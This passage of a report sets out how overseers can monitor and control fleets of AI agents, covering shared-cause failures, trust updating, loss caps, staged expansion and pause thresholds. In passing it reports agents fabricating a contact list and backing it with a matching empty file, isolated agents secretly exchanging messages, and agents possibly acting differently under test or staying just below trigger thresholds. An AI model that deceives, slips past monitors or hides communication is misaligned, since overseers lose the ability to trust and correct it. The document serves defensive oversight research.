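Training remains largely untested. The pilots' results suggest that expertise helps, but the pilots also had a different task and equipment from the students in earlier studies. Lopez and colleagues note that three of the few studies to find component-specific trust ran over several days, so longer practice may help people tell aids apart. Walliser and colleagues recommend carefully designed cues and training, and Chung and Yang's results suggest that remedies may need to be tailored to the individual. Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, found that people were less willing to rely on a robot swarm when more of its robots had degraded, even after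 accounting for how well the swarm performed. They propose displaying a swarm's health and performance to help people avoid abandoning a working swarm or trusting a failed one.

All the designs tested so far were meant to make aids look more or less distinct. An overseer of AI agents needs a display that shows what the agents actually have in common, such as the model version, tools, instructions and sources behind each answer. An experiment could give people such a display, make one agent fail, and check whether they come to distrust all the agents that share the cause of the failure and no others.

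## How should an overseer set and revise trust in a whole population?

Before anything fails, an overseer can work out which agents a failure should count against and how much trust the whole group may lose. The table lists the steps for doing this and how well established each step is.

| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| Keep records at several levels, from the single copy to the group | Statisticians have long combined data this way, but the choice of levels for agents is an inference |
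| Test the group as a group | Established in software and safety engineering |
| Log the conditions that tasks share | Established in reliability engineering |
| After a failure, revise the estimate for every agent that may share the cause | The formula is standard, but the starting probabilities are judgements |
| Limit what the whole group can lose | Established in banking, a proposal for agents |
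| Expand in stages | Common in software releases, but the growth rule for agents is an inference |
| Pause the fleet when failures pass a threshold | Established on stock exchanges, a proposal for agents |

### Five levels of trust

When an agent fails, the overseer should become more suspicious only of agents that share the cause of the failure. To find those agents, it needs records at several levels, and agent IDs that link each logged action to a copy, its configuration and its operator.

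| Level | Evidence that belongs there | What it should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Failures that recur with different tools and instructions | How much all its copies together may put at risk |
| Configuration | Failures that appear only with certain instructions, tools or memory | What copies with that set-up may do |
| Individual copy | What it has read and done in its current run | Whether the run should continue |
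| Operator | Undisclosed changes, false reports, slow repairs | Whether to deal with the operator, and on what terms |
| Group | Results of whole jobs, including the co-failure rate | How much the group may do unchecked |

Each agent should get the strictest limit that any level implies. If a model version comes under suspicion, all copies of it should lose their spending authority, even those whose configurations have no known problems.

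Evidence from one record can also count toward another, at reduced strength. *More Agents, More Reliable?* tested three models that read web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed each substance's official hazard statements. On substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69 and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. None failed on substances with a single statement, but their upper estimates for those substances still differed (7.6%, 11.5% and 13.7%) because the statistical model let failures on one kind of task raise the estimate for the other. An overseer can likewise let failures by one configuration of a model raise the estimate for another configuration of it.

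### Testing the group

A group test runs the agents together, with the tools, memory and reviewers they will have in real use. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a sandbox with few agents and few permitted actions, then gradually adding more of both. The tests should last many rounds, because some failures take time to develop.

One example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, it created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Testing one agent with one question would not have revealed this problem.

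Testers should also introduce faults on purpose. *AI Assurance* (2026), which sets out a testing strategy for companies, suggests making tools return errors, empty search results or malformed responses. Reid and colleagues add missing sub-agents, late replies and tools that contradict each other. Testers can then see whether the group keeps the fault from spreading or makes it worse. They should test reviewers too, for example by slipping known errors into their queue and counting how many they catch.

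The mix of test tasks should match the mix in real use, which engineers call the operational profile. Qwen failed in 43% of runs on substances with several hazard statements and in no other runs. Its expected failure rate is therefore 34% if four fifths of the work involves such substances, but 9% if only one fifth does.

### Counting shared evidence once

The chemical test also shows how easily an overseer can count the same evidence more than once. The researchers submitted each of nine substances to each model ten times. All seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance. Qwen's 30 failures came from three substances, so it must have failed all ten times on each. Those 30 results are in effect three failures, each repeated ten times.

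GPT-5-mini's clean record has the same weakness. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3.3% if its 90 runs were independent, but 28% if only the nine substances count as independent. *More Agents, More Reliable?* puts the effective sample size for the whole test between 9 and 267.

An overseer can avoid treating every task as independent evidence by logging each task's model version, instructions, tools, memory, source documents, customer and time. It can then count how many separate chances each possible cause of failure had to appear. For example, if a cause would affect all the tasks on a given day, a million clean tasks over a 30-day month count as only 30 observations.

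The estimate for a group should also include failures with shared causes. *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses a standard engineering method that splits an agent's failure rate into failures that affect every agent at once and failures that occur independently. Suppose three agents each fail on 5% of tasks and take a majority vote. If their failures are independent, the vote fails on 0.7% of tasks, counting any two failures as a failed vote. If a fifth of each agent's failures have a shared cause, the vote fails on 1.5% of tasks, and adding agents can't bring that below the 1% due to shared failures. If the software that counts the votes also fails on 0.5% of tasks, the group's failure rate rises to 2.0%.

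### Revising trust after one failure

Suppose an overseer deploys a hundred copies of a new model version. The overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the version has a flaw that makes every copy fail on 1% of tasks. Without the flaw, copies fail on 0.1%. The expected failure rate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or 0.19%.

Then a copy fails on the first task. A failure is ten times as likely with the flaw as without it, so the odds of a flaw rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of 53%. The expected failure rate triples to 0.57% for all hundred copies, including the 99 that have not yet done anything.

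This can change whether the overseer should check the copies' work. If a failure costs $1,000, the expected loss from an unchecked task has risen from $1.90 to $5.74. A $5 check that catches every failure is now worth its cost for every copy, though it wasn't before. Replacing the copy that failed would not help if the flaw is real, because the new copy would have the same weights.

The effect is this large only because the overseer has no other results. One failure cancels out about 250 successes. If the version had already completed 1,000 tasks without a failure, the chance of a flaw would have dropped to about 0.001%, and one failure would raise it to only 0.01%. But those successes count only if the flaw could have shown up in those tasks. If it could not, the overseer should go back to something like the original 10%.

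### Narrowing the blame

Suspecting the whole fleet is only a starting point. *POIROT* (2026), a paper on tracing failures in groups of agents, cites evidence that a large share of these failures come from the system's design and the way agents interact, not from the model alone. Suppose the overseer splits the 10% evenly between a flaw in the weights and a flaw in a search tool that half the copies use. A copy with the tool fails. The overseer then runs 500 similar tasks on copies without the tool, and none fails.

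| | Before the failure | After the failure | After 500 clean tasks without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw in the weights | 5% | 26% | 0.4% |
| Chance of a flaw in the tool | 5% | 26% | 36% |
| Expected failure rate with the tool | 0.19% | 0.57% | 0.42% |
| Expected failure rate without the tool | 0.15% | 0.34% | 0.10% |

The overseer can now give copies without the tool their old permissions back, while copies with it remain under suspicion. Another 500 tasks with the tool should nearly settle whether it is faulty, since about five would fail if it is and probably none or one if it isn't.

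The overseer can also restore the state saved just before the failure and change one component at a time. If the failure keeps recurring, stops when only the tool is changed, and returns when the original tool is restored, the configuration is at fault. If the failure recurs regardless of which tools, instructions and memory are used, the model version should stay under suspicion. If it never recurs, the overseer has learned little, because a failure that happens 1% of the time would seldom appear in a few attempts.

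Sometimes no single component is at fault. Reid and colleagues point out that harm can emerge from many actions that were each reasonable. The overseer should include such a failure in the group's record, even if every agent passes its own tests.

### Limiting what the group can lose

Suppose a hundred agents can each lose at most $1,000 a day, and each has a 1% chance of losing that much. The average total loss is the same whether they fail independently or all at once, but a $100,000 loss in one day is far more likely if they fail together.

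| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per day | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Days without any loss | 37% | 99% |
| Loss of $5,000 or more | One day in 290 | One day in 100 |
| Loss of $100,000 | Practically never | One day in 100 |

The overseer therefore also needs to limit the combined loss from agents that could fail from the same cause. If the company could survive a loss of $40,000 in a day, that is the most such a group should be able to lose in a day. A group of 40 agents can keep a limit of $1,000 each, but a group of 100 needs a lower limit of $400 each. Most agents belong to several of these groups, such as those with the same model, tool or supplier, and each group needs its own limit. Bank regulators similarly treat connected borrowers as one borrower and cap what a bank may lend them.

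Losses also build up until somebody stops the agents. If a hundred agents can each spend $100 an hour, and the company needs four hours to notice a problem and stop them, it can lose $40,000. If it could react in two hours, it could let them spend twice as fast without increasing the possible loss.

The company could instead give all the agents one shared budget, so that busy agents can use what others don't need. This also stops an agent from getting around its limit by starting sub-agents with limits of their own. Reid and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a daily pool of credits for an online service. No agent has a reason to hold back, so they use up the credits well before the next day, and all their work stops.

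### Expanding in stages

A company can start with a small, fully checked fleet and expand it as evidence accumulates. Reid and colleagues compare this to assessing an apprentice over time, although they note that an AI, unlike an apprentice, cannot answer for its actions.

The company can use the rule of three to decide how fast to grow the fleet. Suppose each failure costs $1,000, and the company will accept an average loss of $100 a day from scattered failures and $1,000 a day from shared ones. It begins by checking 100 tasks a day. After 30 days without a failure, it has 3,000 clean tasks, which puts an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. At that rate, 100 unchecked tasks a day would lose $100 on average. Another clean month brings the total to 6,000 tasks, which halves the bound and allows 200 tasks a day. After that, the fleet can double with each clean month, because a larger fleet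 also gathers evidence faster.

Evidence about shared failures does not build up faster in a larger fleet. After 30 clean days, the upper bound on the chance of a bad day is 10%, so the company can risk $10,000 on such a day. After 60 clean days, it can risk $20,000.

| Clean days | Unchecked tasks per day | Amount the company can risk on a shared failure | Time to notice and stop a shared failure |
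|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | $10,000 | 144 minutes |
| 60 | 200 | $20,000 | 144 minutes |
| 90 | 400 | $30,000 | 108 minutes |
| 120 | 800 | $40,000 | 72 minutes |

The last column assumes that the agents work evenly around the clock. At 800 tasks a day, a shared failure could cost $800,000 in 24 hours, so the company would have to stop the fleet within 72 minutes to lose no more than $40,000. If it cannot react that fast, it should stop expanding, however good the agents' record is. And if $40,000 is the most it could survive losing, it should not raise the amount at risk any further, even after years without a failure.

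A new model version puts the fleet back at an earlier stage, and a new tool does the same for the copies that use it. A company that replaced its model every month would never get past the first row unless it assumed that each version behaves much like the one before.

### When to pause the fleet

Pausing at the first failure would be too strict for a large fleet. With 10,000 tasks a day and a failure rate of 0.1%, a healthy fleet fails about ten times a day. If the overseer instead pauses the fleet when a block of 1,000 tasks contains at least five failures, a healthy fleet stops about once a month. A fleet with the flaw that causes 1% of tasks to fail has a 97% chance of stopping after the first block, which takes less than two and a half hours. Raising the threshold to six failures reduces false alarms to about two a year but also lowers the chance of catching the flaw in the first block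 to 93%.

These figures assume that the overseer sees every failure. If it checks only a tenth of the tasks, gathering 1,000 results takes a day. The figures also assume that a healthy fleet's failures are independent. If they came in clusters, false alarms would be more common.

One case is enough if the harm is serious or irreversible, for example if an agent breaks into another company's systems. A rule that only counted cases would have missed the rise in serious unauthorised communication in OpenAI's training run.

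An overseer can respond without stopping all work. If a $5 check can catch the failures in time, checking every task is cheaper than giving up work that earns $20 a task. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes automatic circuit breakers like those of stock exchanges. Depending on the danger, the system would raise transaction costs, slow certain agents or pause all non-essential activity. It would return to normal only after an analysis of the problem. The exact triggers would be secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

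A pause has to reach everything the agents have started. Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents can keep running after someone shuts down the agent that launched them. They recommend passing the shutdown signal down the chain and giving agents a time limit. Stopping at the wrong moment can also do harm. An agent that has cancelled a customer's old booking but not yet made the new one should make the new booking or restore the old one before it stops.

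The fleet can restart once tests show that a shared flaw is unlikely enough. After the single failure in the earlier example, about 520 tasks of the same kind without another failure would lower the estimated chance of a flaw from 53% to 1%. A large fleet could run those tasks in a sandbox within minutes, but the results would be weak evidence if the agents behave differently when they detect a test.

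### Three proposals for governing populations

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, proposes four layers of defence for large markets in which many specialised agents might together reach general intelligence. The first is the market itself, which its designers would separate from the outside world. Every agent would have a verified legal owner and put up a deposit before taking on high-stakes work. The other layers are safety standards for individual agents, monitoring by people and software, and outside regulation such as liability and insurance.

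No single layer has to be perfect, but Tomašev and colleagues expect the layers together to be robust only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. That condition could fail if copies of one model serve as the agents, the AI judges that decide whether the agents have fulfilled their contracts, and the AI overseer that decides whether they lose their deposits, because all of them might share a flaw.

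*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by three of the same researchers, deals with agents that hand tasks to one another. It separates an agent's public reputation from the threshold that each client sets for a particular task. Agents with little trust face compulsory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions. Clients divide tasks until they can verify each part. An agent whose reputation suddenly drops automatically loses its permissions, as do the agents further along the same chain of tasks.

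Applied to a fleet, this would penalize one copy for an expected failure rate that all the copies share. In the example with a hundred copies, the one that failed would lose its access and the other 99 would keep theirs. An overseer could fix this by applying the same graduated limits to model versions and configurations. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that dependence on a few models can make failures coincide, but one of its methods for verifying results rewards agents that agree with the majority, which would reward copies for repeating a shared mistake.

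Reid and colleagues come closest to treating the group as the thing to test. They list possible controls for each kind of failure and who can apply them, but they leave the choice to each organisation and say that thresholds are hard to set. Their report is most useful for showing the limits of an overseer's power. A company can pause its own fleet, and a marketplace can suspend its members' agents, but if a failure spreads through infrastructure that many operators share, none of them can stop it alone. No standards body has brought those operators together, and it is unclear whether an operator that ordered a general halt would have legal protection.

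All three are frameworks, not tested systems, and Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures still need development.

### Could fixed rules replace trust?

Some researchers would rather restrict agents than estimate how reliable they are. Hu and colleagues take this view because they think reputation cannot work for language-model agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to regulate the visible dealings between agents than to align the hidden workings of a single powerful system. One option Reid and colleagues describe for agents that deal with strangers is to allow them only narrow tasks and a few harmless tools.

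An agent with no access to the company's money cannot lose it, even if the model has a flaw. This protection doesn't depend on anyone's guess about correlations, or on the agent behaving the same way in tests and in real use.

The overseer still has to decide how strict the rules should be. Requiring a $5 check on every $1,000 task makes financial sense only if agents fail more than 0.5% of the time. Whether to set a spending limit at $400 or $4,000 also depends on how likely agents are to fail and how many might fail together. An overseer who sets such rules without estimating these risks is relying on unexamined assumptions about them.

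Restrictions can also fail for every agent at once. For example, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages. An overseer has to estimate both how well the restrictions work and how well the agents perform.

Fixed rules make most sense for harms too serious for an overseer to learn about by experience. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues call for "safety floors", meaning compulsory checks on things like payments and health data, even when skipping them would save time or money. Beyond those checks, an overseer can decide how much freedom to give an agent based on the evidence about that agent.

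### What the method costs

If each task earns $20, a fleet that does 10,000 tasks a day loses about $17,000 during a two-hour pause. With a threshold of five failures, false alarms cost roughly that much each month. The 1% flaw would cause 90 extra failures a day, and at $1,000 each they would cost $90,000. The rule therefore pays for itself if, about once every five months, it stops such a flaw a day earlier than the company otherwise would have.

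Using different models to avoid shared failures can mean using worse ones. In the chemical test, a majority vote among the three models failed in one of 90 runs, while GPT-5-mini alone never failed. One failure is too few to show that the vote was worse, but a company would pay for three models without a clear benefit. *More Agents, More Reliable?* also calculates that if the voting software failed 5% of the time, the group would be hardly more reliable than the middle model. Errors can also spread despite diversity, as they did among AI Village's agents, which came from several companies.

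A second model may be more useful as a backup than as a voter. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests naming a backup agent in advance to take over if the first fails to deliver. For a fleet, the backup should run on a different model, since pausing the fleet's model would otherwise stop the backup too.

In a market, careful operators may also lose business to careless ones, because safety checks make their agents slower and more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let these agents charge more, but they acknowledge that costs and risks are often hard to estimate in advance.

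Audits are probably the hardest part to scale. A company with ten sets of instructions, ten sets of tools and ten memory stores can build 1,000 configurations. Showing that each one fails on less than 0.1% of tasks would take 3,000 tasks without a failure per configuration. That is three million tasks, which would cost $15 million to check at $5 each. A new model version could make much of that evidence obsolete. Pooling results across configurations reduces the cost, but requires assuming that they fail alike.

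Testing them in groups is harder still, because 1,000 configurations form almost 500,000 pairs, and the same pair can produce different results each time it runs. An overseer can test only a small fraction of these pairs. It makes sense to begin with the components that most agents share, because a flaw in one of those would put the most money at risk.
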